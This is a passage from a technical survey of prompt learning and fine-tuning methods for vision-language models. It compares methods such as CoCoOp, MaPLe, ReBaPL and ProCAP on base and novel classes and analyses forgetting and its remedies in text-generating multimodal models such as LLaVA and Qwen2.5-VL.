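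| MMA | 79.72 | 72.58 | 73.16 |

DMC beats the re-run of MERGETUNE by 0.78 points with CoOp, where it is ahead on nine of the 11 datasets, and by 0.33 points with KgCoOp, where it is ahead on eight. The clearest gain is on StanfordCars with CoOp, where the score rises from 73.38 to 75.21 and results barely vary between seeds. The largest gain is 2.30 points on EuroSAT, but the standard deviation between seeds there is 3.65.

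The margins are small, and the comparison isn't quite even. Marouf and colleagues score DMC at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on base classes, but MERGETUNE at its last checkpoint. Their re-run of MERGETUNE also scores lower than the original paper's results, which are 77.24 with CoOp and 77.98 with KgCoOp. The two papers average differently, but that accounts for only a few tenths of a point. With KgCoOp, the original MERGETUNE result is higher than DMC's, which is only 0.05 points above plain KgCoOp.

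An ablation on four datasets shows what each part contributes.

| Version, starting from CoOp | Average HM on four datasets |
|---|---|
| One prompt with anchor and path (MERGETUNE) | 81.48 |
| Two prompts with path, no anchor | 78.07 |
| Two prompts with path and anchor | 81.84 |
| Two prompts with path, anchor and Visual Anchor (DMC) | 81.95 |

The second prompt adds 0.36 points and the Visual Anchor adds 0.11, while the anchor adds nearly four points. Without the anchor, both prompts specialise in the base classes and end up nearly the same.

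To check whether DMC does better only because it has more parameters, Marouf and colleagues trained CoOp with 16 vectors, twice as many as DMC's two prompts have together. CoOp scored 1.07 to 5.07 points below DMC across all four datasets. But this larger prompt had no anchor, so the test mostly repeats the finding that anchors help. A larger anchored prompt would be a better control.

Existing methods with one set of prompts already do better than DMC. PromptSRC's published harmonic mean is 79.97, or 79.8 when averaged as in DMC's table, about 2.5 points above DMC's best. PromptSRC also trains its prompts on a weighted sum of losses, but it has prompts in several layers of both encoders. The location of the trainable parts therefore seems to matter more than giving each aim its own prompt.

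With MMA, DMC trains two copies of the adapters whose text features have an average cosine of 0.996, so every mixture of the two is practically the same classifier. With CoOp, the average is 0.628. DMC with MMA still scores 0.58 points above the re-run of MERGETUNE, but both are more than six points below MMA alone. Both are also only a point or two above frozen CLIP's 71.59, so the adapters may have changed the model very little, which would explain why the copies are so similar.

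Marouf and colleagues then raised the scale of the general copy's adapters from 0.001 to 0.01. The cosine fell to 0.95 on Flowers102, and the harmonic mean rose from 76.37 to 79.18. At a scale of 0.1, the cosine fell further to 0.78, novel accuracy dropped to 61.09%, and the harmonic mean dropped to 73.78. The two endpoints have to differ for mixing to have any effect, but each also has to be a good classifier.

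DMC gave a larger gain with LoRA in the text encoder, raising the harmonic mean on Flowers102 from 73.03 to 84.37. However, the LoRA baseline was poorly tuned, with a base accuracy of only 69.5%, and the gain on Caltech101 was 0.3 points.

### Choosing the mixing weight

The user of a model with two endpoints has to choose $\alpha$. Base accuracy rises and novel accuracy falls as $\alpha$ grows, so choosing it with labelled images of the base classes always favours the specialised end. When Marouf and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by validation accuracy on base classes, they got $\alpha = 1.0$ on Flowers102, and the harmonic mean was 7.19 points lower than with the best choice.

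They also split the base classes into random halves and treated one half as novel. This picked the same values of $\alpha$, because the prompts had trained on both halves. The best automatic rule they found balances validation accuracy against drift from the frozen text features. On four datasets it came within 0.22 points of the best choice on average, but the rule has a weight that also needs tuning. A fixed $\alpha$ of 0.2 came within 0.19 points.

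Marouf and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 using Flowers102 and Caltech101, which required labelled images of those datasets' novel classes. This weight carries over well, losing 0.18 points on average on eight other datasets. Of the 55 possible pairs of datasets, 47 would have led to a weight between 0.15 and 0.25. The worst pair, Food101 and ImageNet, gives 0.45 and loses 1.19 points elsewhere. Marouf and colleagues did not try choosing the weight by holding some base classes out of training.

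## Prompts that vary with the image, random prompts and outside text

Most of the methods described so far train a single prompt on only the base classes and use it for every image. Some methods compute a new prompt for each image, or train several prompts and average their predictions. Others add information about classes that have no labelled images.

### A new prompt for each image

CoCoOp, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a small network $h$ to CoOp. The network takes the image feature $f$ and outputs a shift, which CoCoOp adds to every vector $v_m$ of the learned prompt:

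$$v_m(x) = v_m + h(f)$$

The network has two linear layers with a ReLU between them and trains together with the prompt vectors. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a prompt adapted to each image, much like a caption, is less likely to specialise in one set of classes.

However, the network's output need not depend on the image. If $h$ gives the same output for every image, CoCoOp is CoOp with a different fixed prompt. Also, when the image shows a novel class, the shift comes from a network trained only on base-class images.

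Compared with CoOp, CoCoOp lowers average base accuracy from 82.69% to 80.47% and raises novel accuracy from 63.22% to 71.69%. This recovers more than three quarters of CoOp's loss on novel classes, but CoCoOp's average there is still 2.5 points below the frozen model's, and it scores lower than the frozen model on seven of the 11 datasets. Nearly half of the average shortfall comes from FGVCAircraft, where CoCoOp scores 23.71%, more than 12 points below the frozen model.

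Stopping training early can give similar results without the extra network. In the DPC experiments, plain CoOp stopped after five epochs scored within a point of CoCoOp on base classes and 2.5 points higher on novel ones. But CoCoOp seems less sensitive to training length, as the PERL comparison showed.

More training images don't necessarily help CoCoOp on novel classes. *Plug-and-play Class-aware Knowledge Injection for Prompt Learning with Visual-Language Model* (Yin, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods with different numbers of shots. The table averages the results over ten datasets, excluding ImageNet. On the same datasets, the frozen model averages 69.0% on base classes and 74.9% on novel ones.

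| Shots | CoOp: base (%) | CoOp: novel (%) | CoCoOp: base (%) | CoCoOp: novel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 | 75.1 |
| 4 | 77.1 | 72.3 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| 16 | 83.0 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 71.8 |

When training goes from four to 16 images per class, CoCoOp loses 3.5 points on novel classes, almost as much as CoOp. About three quarters of CoCoOp's drop comes from FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT. More images per class mean more training steps per epoch, so longer training may be part of the cause.

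CoCoOp is also slow. CoOp encodes each class name once and reuses the text feature for every image, but CoCoOp re-encodes every class name for each image. ImageNet's base half has 500 classes and 25,000 test images, so CoCoOp encodes 12.5 million prompts, while CoOp encodes 500.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) also fits the prompt to each image, but without labelled images. It adjusts the prompt on each test image to make the model's prediction more confident, which doesn't help when the prediction is wrong. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, TPT averaged 67.6% on base classes and 73.7% on novel ones, slightly below the frozen model on both. Starting TPT from CoCoOp's prompt was much worse, and accuracy on the novel classes of Flowers102 fell from 76.5% to 52.8%.

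### Linking the prompts in the two encoders

MaPLe changes both image and text features, but its learned prompts are the same for every image, so it encodes each class name only once. Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues (2025) explain in *ReBaPL* that MaPLe's linear maps from text prompts to image prompts let gradients from both encoders reach the text prompts and discourage the text and image prompts from adapting independently. But the maps hardly limit what the image prompts can be, because MaPLe uses two prompt vectors per layer and a linear map can send two linearly independent vectors to any two targets. The maps therefore mainly affect how the prompts change during training.

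MaPLe, which links its text and image prompts, averages 82.28% on base classes and 75.14% on novel ones. Separate deep prompts score 84.21% and 71.79% in the comparison by Farina and colleagues, so the link may improve novel accuracy while lowering base accuracy. Training length may also explain the difference. MaPLe normally trains for five epochs, and when Bendou and colleagues trained it for 15 on Flowers102, base accuracy rose from 96.33% to 97.23% while novel accuracy fell from 73.33% to 70.90%.

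About 90% of MaPLe's average gain over the frozen model on novel classes comes from EuroSAT. Over the other ten datasets, the two models' averages differ by only 0.1 points.

### Averaging over many prompts

Many different prompts can fit the same few training images. Ordinary training picks one of them, while Bayesian prompt learning tries to keep a range. It gives each prompt $v$ a probability that depends on the training data $D$:

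$$p(v \mid D) \propto p(D \mid v)\, p(v)$$

The first factor on the right is high if the prompt gives the training images their correct labels. The second, called the prior, expresses how plausible the prompt was before training. The result is the posterior distribution. At test time, the model draws $S$ prompts from the posterior and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, v_s)$$

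The earlier example of a prompt with two numbers shows how averaging probabilities across prompts can help. The changes $(0.2, 0.04)$ and $(0.16, 0.24)$ gave the same base margin, but the first gave a novel margin of −0.028 and the second gave 0.152. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the first prompt gives the correct novel class a probability of about 6% and the second nearly 100%. The average is 53%, so the model classifies the image correctly.

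But the training data contain only base classes, so the posterior cannot be used to identify which of these two prompts is harmful. If most of the sampled prompts were like the first, the average would be wrong too. Adaptive Particle-based Prompt Learning (APP), a Bayesian method that trains several interacting prompts, averages only 65.8% on novel classes in the results Bendou and colleagues list.

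ReBaPL samples prompts by adding noise to training. In its simplest form, a step is

$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha \nabla U(v) + \sqrt{2\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $U$ is the negative logarithm of the posterior, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the prompt towards a good fit, and the noise keeps it moving around the region of good fits. ReBaPL uses a version with momentum and runs it in three cycles of five epochs. Each cycle starts with large steps to explore and ends with small ones, and ReBaPL saves the final prompt. It then averages the predictions of the three saved prompts.

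The three cycles could end at similar prompts, so ReBaPL adds a repulsion term, $1/(d^2 + \varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the distance between the sets of features that the current and earlier prompts produce and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The term is large when the sets are alike. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance are two ways to measure $d$. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets, with ReBaPL added to MaPLe.

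| Version | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.03 | 75.03 | 78.37 |
| Sampling without repulsion | 83.39 | 75.47 | 79.23 |
| Sampling with repulsion, Wasserstein | 83.39 | 75.86 | 79.45 |
| Sampling with repulsion, MMD | 83.28 | 76.08 | 79.52 |

The paper reports a harmonic mean of 78.93 for sampling without repulsion, but its base and novel accuracies yield 79.23. Sampling accounts for about three quarters of the gain in harmonic mean. Repulsion adds at most 0.3 points, though it accounts for more than half of the gain on novel classes.

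The benefit seems to come from averaging rather than from noise in training. On DTD, a single prompt from ReBaPL has a harmonic mean of about 67.5, almost the same as MaPLe's 67.4. Three cycles give about 70.5 and ten give about 72. Taking more prompts from the same cycle hardly helps; on Flowers102, going from one to five raises the harmonic mean from 84.07 to 84.22.

Bendou and colleagues did not compare Bayesian sampling with training MaPLe three times from different starting points and averaging the predictions, so it remains unclear which is better. They did check that longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. Training MaPLe for 15 epochs on Flowers102 took about as long as ReBaPL but gave a harmonic mean of 82.00, compared with ReBaPL's 84.35. Using three prompts also requires three passes per test image. Running these in parallel on four graphics processors took 277 milliseconds,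 compared with 242 for one pass.

### Random prompts in training only

During training, ProCAP draws each number in the prompt from a normal distribution with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. At test time it uses only the means, so it doesn't average over different prompts.

Noise in training can still affect which prompt it finds. For small $\sigma$, the average loss is approximately

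$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big] \approx L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \mu_j^2}$$

The second term is large where the loss curves steeply, so adding noise steers training towards prompts that still work when they are changed slightly. The sharpness-aware training in *SAMPLe* has a similar aim, and it improved CoOp's transfer to other datasets.

ProCAP averages 85.43% on base classes and 77.61% on novel ones, for a harmonic mean of 81.33. More than half of its novel-class gain over the frozen model comes from EuroSAT. Besides the noise, ProCAP differs from MaPLe in that it uses attention layers to pass information in both directions between the image and text prompts, and adds a contrastive loss that pulls images towards the text features of their own classes. Abbas and colleagues tested the method's parts on DTD, EuroSAT, OxfordPets and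 StanfordCars, and the values in their ablation match its harmonic means on those datasets.

| Version | Average HM on four datasets |
|---|---|
| MaPLe-style baseline | 79.46 |
| Full ProCAP | 84.86 |
| Without two-way attention | 84.21 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 84.05 |
| Without the KL penalty | 84.40 |
| Without the L2 penalty | 84.49 |
| Without the noise and both penalties | 83.92 |

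Removing the noise lowers the score by 0.94 points, the largest single drop, but that version also lacks both penalties. Removing the penalties one at a time lowers it by 0.46 and 0.37 points. If these effects are additive, the noise itself contributes only about 0.1 points.

Even the effects of the penalties may be chance. The KL penalty keeps the prompt distribution near a standard normal one. For each number in the prompt, it equals

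$$\frac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big)$$

so it already penalises $\mu^2$, as the L2 penalty does. With ProCAP's weights of $10^{-5}$ for KL and $10^{-6}$ for L2, the two together penalise $\mu^2$ with a weight of $6 \times 10^{-6}$, and removing L2 lowers this only to $5 \times 10^{-6}$. It is hard to see why such a small change would cost 0.37 points. Abbas and colleagues ran the ablation with one random seed, and on DTD and EuroSAT the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.6.

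Removing any one part of ProCAP does not account for the gap of more than five points between it and the MaPLe-style baseline. Some of the gap may come from features that all ProCAP versions share, such as the starting phrases that Abbas and colleagues wrote for each dataset. Training for 50 epochs instead of ten also raised ProCAP's scores on the two groups of classes, from 84.05% and 76.40% to 85.43% and 77.61%.

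### Concepts, attributes and other classes' prompts

A class name gives the text encoder little information, and extra text can supply what a few training images leave out. CoPrompt and ManiPT use descriptions from a language model as anchors. Sang and colleagues instead use short concept phrases, such as "dense tree canopy" for forests in satellite images. They average the frozen text features of each class's phrases into one concept feature.

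During training, a penalty keeps the learned text features of the base classes near these concept features. At test time, the model mixes the scores from the learned prompt with the scores from the concept features, which also cover the novel classes. The table shows the separate effects of the penalty and the mixing on EuroSAT with four shots.

| Version | Base (%) | Novel (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
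| CoOp | 79.8 | 56.3 | 66.0 |
| Penalty only | 79.9 | 56.6 | 66.3 |
| Mixing only, 10% concept scores | 79.6 | 58.8 | 67.6 |
| Penalty and mixing, 10% | 79.7 | 60.6 | 68.9 |
| Penalty and mixing, 40% | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.5 |

The penalty does little by itself, and most of the gain depends on using phrases for the novel classes at test time. Novel accuracy is still rising when the frozen concept features' share reaches 40%, the highest Sang and colleagues tried, so these features might classify the novel classes even better on their own. If so, the prompt has learned nothing useful for those classes.

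The quality of the phrases probably matters. On OxfordPets, Sang and colleagues used generic templates to produce phrases such as "Siamese cat texture", and the harmonic mean fell by 0.1. The results also vary a lot with the random seed. On DTD, the method gained 0.6 points with one seed and 3.9 with another.

ATPrompt, from *Advancing Textual Prompt Learning with Anchored Attributes* (2025), puts general attribute words, such as "colour" and "shape", among the trainable vectors of the prompt. A language model generates candidate attributes, and a search picks those that suit the dataset. The same words apply to every class, so ATPrompt needs no separate description of a novel class. The fixed words may keep the prompt tied to properties that novel classes also have, but training still fits the vectors around them only to base classes.

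CAKI, the method of Yin and colleagues, gets its extra information from the base classes. It learns a separate prompt for each base class and stores it under the frozen text feature of the class name. For each test image, it retrieves the prompts of the best-matching base classes, averages their predictions weighted by the match, and adds this average to the prediction of an existing method such as CoOp. CAKI can therefore use prompts from similar base classes for an image from a novel class. For example, it might use a prompt learned from cats for a picture of a tiger.

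With one shot, adding CAKI to CoOp raises average novel accuracy over the ten datasets from 72.8% to 74.4%, slightly below the frozen model's 74.9%. With 16 shots, adding it to PromptSRC raises novel accuracy from 76.6% to 77.2%. Averaging several predictions could explain part of these gains, as it does for ReBaPL. Yin and colleagues report that a pool of prompts shared between classes does much worse, which suggests that separate prompts for each class also contribute.

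### Training with the names of classes that have no images

Some methods also train with the names of classes outside the base task. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPL, which adds such names to the list of possible classes in each training task. EMPL then samples combinations of image features and prompts for which the model gives the added classes very little probability, and trains the model to raise that probability. This counteracts ordinary training's tendency to push every image towards the base classes.

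Adding EMPL to CoOp raises average novel accuracy from 63.22% to 70.93% and leaves base accuracy almost unchanged at 82.73%. The gain is much smaller for ProDA, which already learns a distribution of prompts, with novel accuracy rising from 72.29% to 73.27%. On DTD, using more added names per batch improved novel accuracy until the gains levelled off, so the names seem to account for part of the improvement. Sampling also slows training, which takes about three times as long as with CoOp.

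OGEN, from *Overcoming the Pitfalls of Vision-Language Model Finetuning for OOD Generalization* (2024), generates image features for classes that have only a name. Its generator finds known classes with similar names in the text encoder's feature space and uses their image features to estimate those of the new class. The model is then trained on the synthetic features as labelled examples of the new class.

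CoOp's gradient contains only the margins between base classes, and OGEN fills this gap by adding margins that involve the unknown classes. These extra gradients help only if the synthetic features are accurate. If the generator places a new flower too close to a familiar one, training will improve the wrong margin.

### Learning from a larger model on unlabelled images

PromptKD (2024) uses real images of the novel classes, without their labels. It adapts a larger CLIP model, the teacher, to the labelled base classes. The teacher then predicts class probabilities for unlabelled images from the dataset's training set, which includes both base and novel classes. PromptKD trains the prompts of a smaller model, the student, to match those probabilities by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The novel classes therefore contribute to the loss, and training takes their margins into account,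 but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

PromptKD trains its student on unlabelled images of the novel classes, with a stronger model as the teacher. Its accuracy on those classes therefore largely measures how well the teacher's knowledge transfers to a smaller network. A fair comparison would train the other method with the same images and the same teacher. The table compares what the methods use in training.

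| Method | Names of classes without labelled images | Images of novel classes | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp, MaPLe, ReBaPL, CAKI | No | No | None |
| ProCAP | No | No | Starting phrases written for each dataset |
| ATPrompt | Not needed | No | Attributes proposed by a language model |
| Concept phrases (Sang and colleagues) | Only at test time, with phrases | No | Handwritten or template phrases |
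| EMPL | Yes | No | A wider vocabulary of class names |
| OGEN | Yes | Synthetic features only | None |
| PromptKD | Yes | Yes, unlabelled | A larger teacher model |

Using this information is sensible for someone who already knows the future classes and has unlabelled pictures of them. A method that needs neither is more useful when new class names appear only after training.

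## Tuned models that generate text

CLIP picks from a list of names supplied by the user. Many newer vision-language models instead write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the same model can caption a photograph, read a chart or count objects. The split into base and novel classes doesn't fit these models. Damage from tuning on one task shows up as lower scores on other tasks, answers in the wrong format, or answers taken from the training labels regardless of the question.

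Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a set of vectors. A connector, which can be a single linear layer, maps these vectors to the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. The language model takes the mapped vectors along with the question and predicts the answer.

Users usually freeze the image encoder and train the language model or a module inside it. *Show Me the Answer* (2026), a study of locating charts on dashboards, took a typical approach and applied rank-8 LoRA to every linear layer of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Tuning all the weights would have needed more than 60 GB of memory, and the available processor had only 24 GB.

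### LLaVA tuned on one image dataset

Zhai, Tong and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023). They tuned the 7B version of LLaVA, whose connector is a linear layer, on one image dataset at a time. Some runs trained only the connector, and others also trained LoRA adapters in the language model. They asked each tuned model to classify images from the other datasets, listing the allowed class names in the question, and used GPT-3.5 to judge each answer. The table covers the three photographic datasets, including miniImagenet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes.

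| Trained on | Tested on | Before tuning (%) | Connector, 1 epoch (%) | Connector, 3 epochs (%) | LoRA, 1 epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.53 | 47.34 | 36.24 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | miniImagenet | 14.12 | 34.90 | 30.76 | 15.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.71 | 64.54 | 31.54 | 3.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet | 14.12 | 33.86 | 22.61 | 13.17 |
| miniImagenet | CIFAR-10 | 56.71 | 49.46 | 38.99 | 8.04 |
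| miniImagenet | CIFAR-100 | 34.53 | 38.07 | 24.99 | 4.78 |

Training the connector raised accuracy in five of the six rows after one epoch, but accuracy fell in all six over the next two epochs. With LoRA, accuracy was already lower in five rows after one epoch. The first test came after a full epoch, so it would not have shown any earlier benefit.

Zhai and colleagues credit the early gain to better alignment between image and text features, but much of it seems to come from answer format. They also scored some models by matching each answer to the class name with the nearest CLIP text feature, which gives credit for a rambling answer that contains the right idea. By this measure, one epoch of connector training on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 44.87% to 45.43% and on miniImagenet from 28.35% to 27.08%, compared with gains of 13 and 21 points under the original scoring. The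 resemblance to the early phase in CLIP, where accuracy on novel classes can rise before it falls, may therefore be partly superficial.

The scoring rule affects measured drops in accuracy just as much. After LoRA training on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the model responded to an image of a plane with "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5 marked such answers wrong, and under its scoring, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.71% before tuning to 7.03% after. With text matching, it fell from 68.10% to 61.95%.

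Other losses remain under both measures. LoRA training on CIFAR-10 left accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 3.06% by one measure and 6.06% by the other, because the model kept giving the ten names it learned in training. It answered "dog" for 95% of miniImagenet's French bulldogs. It called aircraft carriers ships in three quarters of cases and airplanes in the rest. The model evidently still recognised what was in the pictures, but it did not choose from the list of names in the question.

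### Which weights do the damage

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, compared the effects of training different parts of three newer models. They taught the models five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. They used eight other benchmarks, on subjects such as diagrams, documents and science questions, to measure how much performance the models lost on other tasks.

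Each layer of the language model has an attention block, which gathers information from other positions, and an MLP block, which computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ set how strongly each hidden unit responds. $W_{\text{down}}$ sets what each unit adds to the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

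The table shows the average gain on each skill just after training on it, and the change on the eight other benchmarks after training on all five skills. The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three task orders, while the others come from one order.

| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision: skill / other | LLaVA-NeXT: skill / other | Qwen2.5-VL: skill / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 / −27.4 | +31.7 / −32.0 | +17.3 / −17.5 |
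| Language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| MLP blocks | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP blocks without $W_{\text{down}}$ | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention blocks | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |

The number of trained parameters doesn't explain these losses. In LLaVA-OneVision, training 3.8 billion MLP parameters, excluding $W_{\text{down}}$, causes a loss of 2.1 points. Training the image encoder, which has only 0.4 billion parameters, causes a loss of 10.8 points and improves the skills by just 9.6.

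Training on a single task does far less damage than training on the sequence. Tuning all of LLaVA-OneVision on one skill lowers scores on the other benchmarks by 3.2 points on average. The size of the loss has little to do with how much the model learns. Training on birds raises the score for that skill by 37 points with no loss elsewhere, while training on counting brings a gain of 19 points and a loss of 9 points on the other benchmarks.

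Studies from 2026 mostly find that LoRA preserves more of a model's existing abilities than full tuning does. In *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026), both methods taught a model to plan the steps for answering a visual question about equally well. However, the fully tuned model could no longer respond properly to ordinary visual questions, while the LoRA model still could. The paper suggests that full tuning fitted the model too closely to the planning instructions.

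As with CLIP, part of LoRA's advantage may be that it changes the model less. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) compared LoRA with full tuning for unlearning, or removing chosen facts from a multimodal model. Accuracy on those facts was 3.8 to 13.2 points lower after full tuning than after LoRA, but accuracy on facts the model was meant to keep was also 5.3 to 9.1 points lower.

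LoRA can still damage what a model learned earlier, and full tuning does not always do so. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) tuned a Qwen model on one medical dataset and then on another from a different field. With ordinary LoRA, performance on the first dataset dropped by more than 50%. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on everyday photographs without captions or labels. LoRA and full tuning both improved captioning, question answering and reasoning, with larger gains for LoRA. That training had no narrow set of correct answers that the model could default to.

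### A bias towards the training answers

Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a shift in which words the model tends to produce. They formed this idea after noticing that lost scores could come back. When they tuned all of Qwen2.5-VL's weights on one task after another, its average on the eight benchmarks fell from 77.9% to 70.0% after the bird task and to 15.3% after counting, then rose to 50.8% after medical questions and 71.5% after text reading. None of these stages repeated the benchmarks' own training data, so the model can't have lost most of the underlying knowledge.

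The scores after tuning on counting support the same conclusion. The model scored 0.1% or less on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. Guessing letters would get about a quarter right, so the model must have stopped giving answers in the required form. Its counting score also fell, from 58.6% before any tuning to 50.6%.

A short calculation shows how such a bias can spread between tasks. The language model scores each token $v$ by a dot product $u_v^\top r$, where $r$ is the final vector at the current position and $u_v$ is a fixed vector for the token. If tuning adds the same vector $\mu$ to $r$ for every input, the score becomes

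$$u_v^\top (r + \mu) = u_v^\top r + u_v^\top \mu$$

Each token then gets a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the picture or question. Suppose a caption would begin with "A" with a probability of 95% and "There" with 5%. If counting answers all begin "There are", training might give "There" a bonus of 4 relative to "A". That multiplies its odds by about 55, and "There" becomes the more likely opening by nearly three to one. The rest of the caption follows from that word. (The calculation leaves out the normalisation before the output layer.)

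In tests, the tuned models captioned a picture of knitted boots with a count of the boots. To measure this bias toward numbers, Zhu and colleagues had LLaVA-OneVision caption 100 ordinary images at several points during training on counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability among 38 number tokens. Across training steps and methods, a higher average of these probabilities correlated with lower scores on the other benchmarks (rank correlation −0.84). The bias also weakened when the scores recovered after the medical questions.

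That is a correlation, but freezing parts of the model gives more direct evidence. Most of the change in token scores came from the MLP blocks in the last few layers. Training only the first 23 of the 28 layers taught the skills about as well as training all of them, with much less loss on other tasks. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ also helped, as expected from the explanation, but it can't block the bias completely. Each MLP block has 18,944 hidden units and an output of only 3,584 numbers, so changing how strongly the units respond can still push the output in almost any direction. With $W_{\text{down}}$ frozen, Qwen2.5-VL's score on other tasks still fell from 75.8% to 66.1% during training on counting.

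Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, looked for the constant vector itself. They compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with those of a released biomedical version. The original scores 55.0% on MMStar, a general benchmark, while the biomedical version scores 34.7%. The average difference between their vectors was about as large with a blank image as with a real one, so most of it did not depend on the picture. Subtracting 60% of this difference at eight layers raised the biomedical version's score to 45.7%, recovering about half of the loss.

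The controls make this result less clear-cut. Subtracting the full difference lowered the score to 24.8%, perhaps because each layer passes its shift on to the next, so eight subtractions remove too much. Random vectors gave averages of up to 38.6%, and one random run reached 46.7%. But the method also recovered 58–77% of the loss on three other benchmarks and worked on a LLaVA model. It recovered only 2% on a Llama model that receives image information through separate attention layers.

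Wrong formats can have other causes. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, tested the language models inside released vision-language models on text alone. In five main comparisons with text-only models, these models scored 1.8 to 9.6 points lower on following exact instructions, while their knowledge declined much less. Choi and colleagues link this to attention sinks, early positions in the text that receive much of the model's attention and that multimodal training can weaken. The strength of the sink in the text-only model predicted the size of the loss almost perfectly, but across only six pairs of models. If Choi and colleagues are right, a model may have lost some of its ability to follow instructions before a user starts to tune it.

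### Distillation and other remedies

Distillation is an anchor penalty on the words that the model predicts. Zhu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the model from before the current task and use the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda \tau^2}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{softmax}(z^0_j/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\text{softmax}(z_j/\tau)\Big)$$

Here $z^0_j$ and $z_j$ are the frozen and tuned models' scores for every token in the vocabulary at position $j$ of the training answer. $S$ is a random set of up to 1,000 positions, $\lambda$ is 1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 2.

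Both models see the same image, question and preceding words of the correct answer. Dividing the scores by 2 gives unlikely tokens more influence, so odds of 10,000 to one become 100 to one. Like KgCoOp's penalty, the distillation term is computed only on the training task, but it also protects other tasks because they use the same weights.

The next table compares remedies for LLaVA-OneVision after all five skills in one fixed order.

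| Method | Average on the five skills (%) | Average on the eight other benchmarks (%) | Training images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 43.9 | 76.4 | – |
| MLP blocks | 72.0 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| MLP blocks with distillation | 71.0 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| MLP blocks without $W_{\text{down}}$ | 73.4 | 76.2 | 1.45 |
| Attention blocks | 66.6 | 76.5 | 1.46 |
| LoRA on the MLP blocks | 60.8 | 72.2 | 1.27 |

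Distillation recovers 3.1 of the 3.6 points lost on other benchmarks but lowers the skills average by one point. It also needs a second copy of the model in memory and nearly halves the training speed. Freezing $W_{\text{down}}$ does slightly better on both averages without the extra memory or the slowdown. LoRA loses as much here as training the MLP blocks in full and gains much less. This is one LoRA set-up in one task order, but it shows that LoRA's effect depends on where it is placed in the model and what it is trained on.

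*Model-Dowser* (Hwang, Nguyen and Kim, 2026) selects individual weights to freeze instead of whole matrices. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size, the size of its input and the sensitivity of the model's output to the unit the weight feeds. It then freezes the highest-scoring weights and trains the rest. The model generates the text used for scoring, so the method doesn't need the original training data. Hwang and colleagues also find that forgetting gets worse as tuning extends from the last layers to earlier ones. This is consistent with the finding that late layers carry most of the bias, since the runs that tune earlier layers also tune the late ones.

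Replaying general data during tuning has had mixed results. In Zeng and colleagues' biomedical LoRA runs, replacing half of the training data with general examples improved the model's predictions on general questions more than penalising the average internal shift. Combining that penalty with one on predictions for blank images worked slightly better than replay. But their LoRA run without any remedy scored 55.5% on MMStar, the same as the original model in that comparison, so there was no loss on that benchmark for the remedies to repair. For robot control, *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that tuning Qwen3-VL-4B only on robot movements cut its score on POPE, a test of whether models recognise which objects are present, from 88.87% to 0.04%. An equal mix of robot data and general visual questions did not prevent the degradation.

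### How far the parallel with CLIP goes

In both CLIP and text-generating models, training on one task can harm others through weights the tasks share, and penalties that keep predictions near the frozen model's reduce the harm. The models differ mainly in how their output can go wrong. A vector added equally to all of CLIP's text features cancels out when classes are compared, but a constant shift inside a language model favours some words over others in every answer. CLIP's errors on novel classes are always wrong choices from the user's list, while a text-generating model can recognise the object and still be marked wrong because it replies with a number or a training label. Some of its lost accuracy therefore returns when further training changes how it answers.

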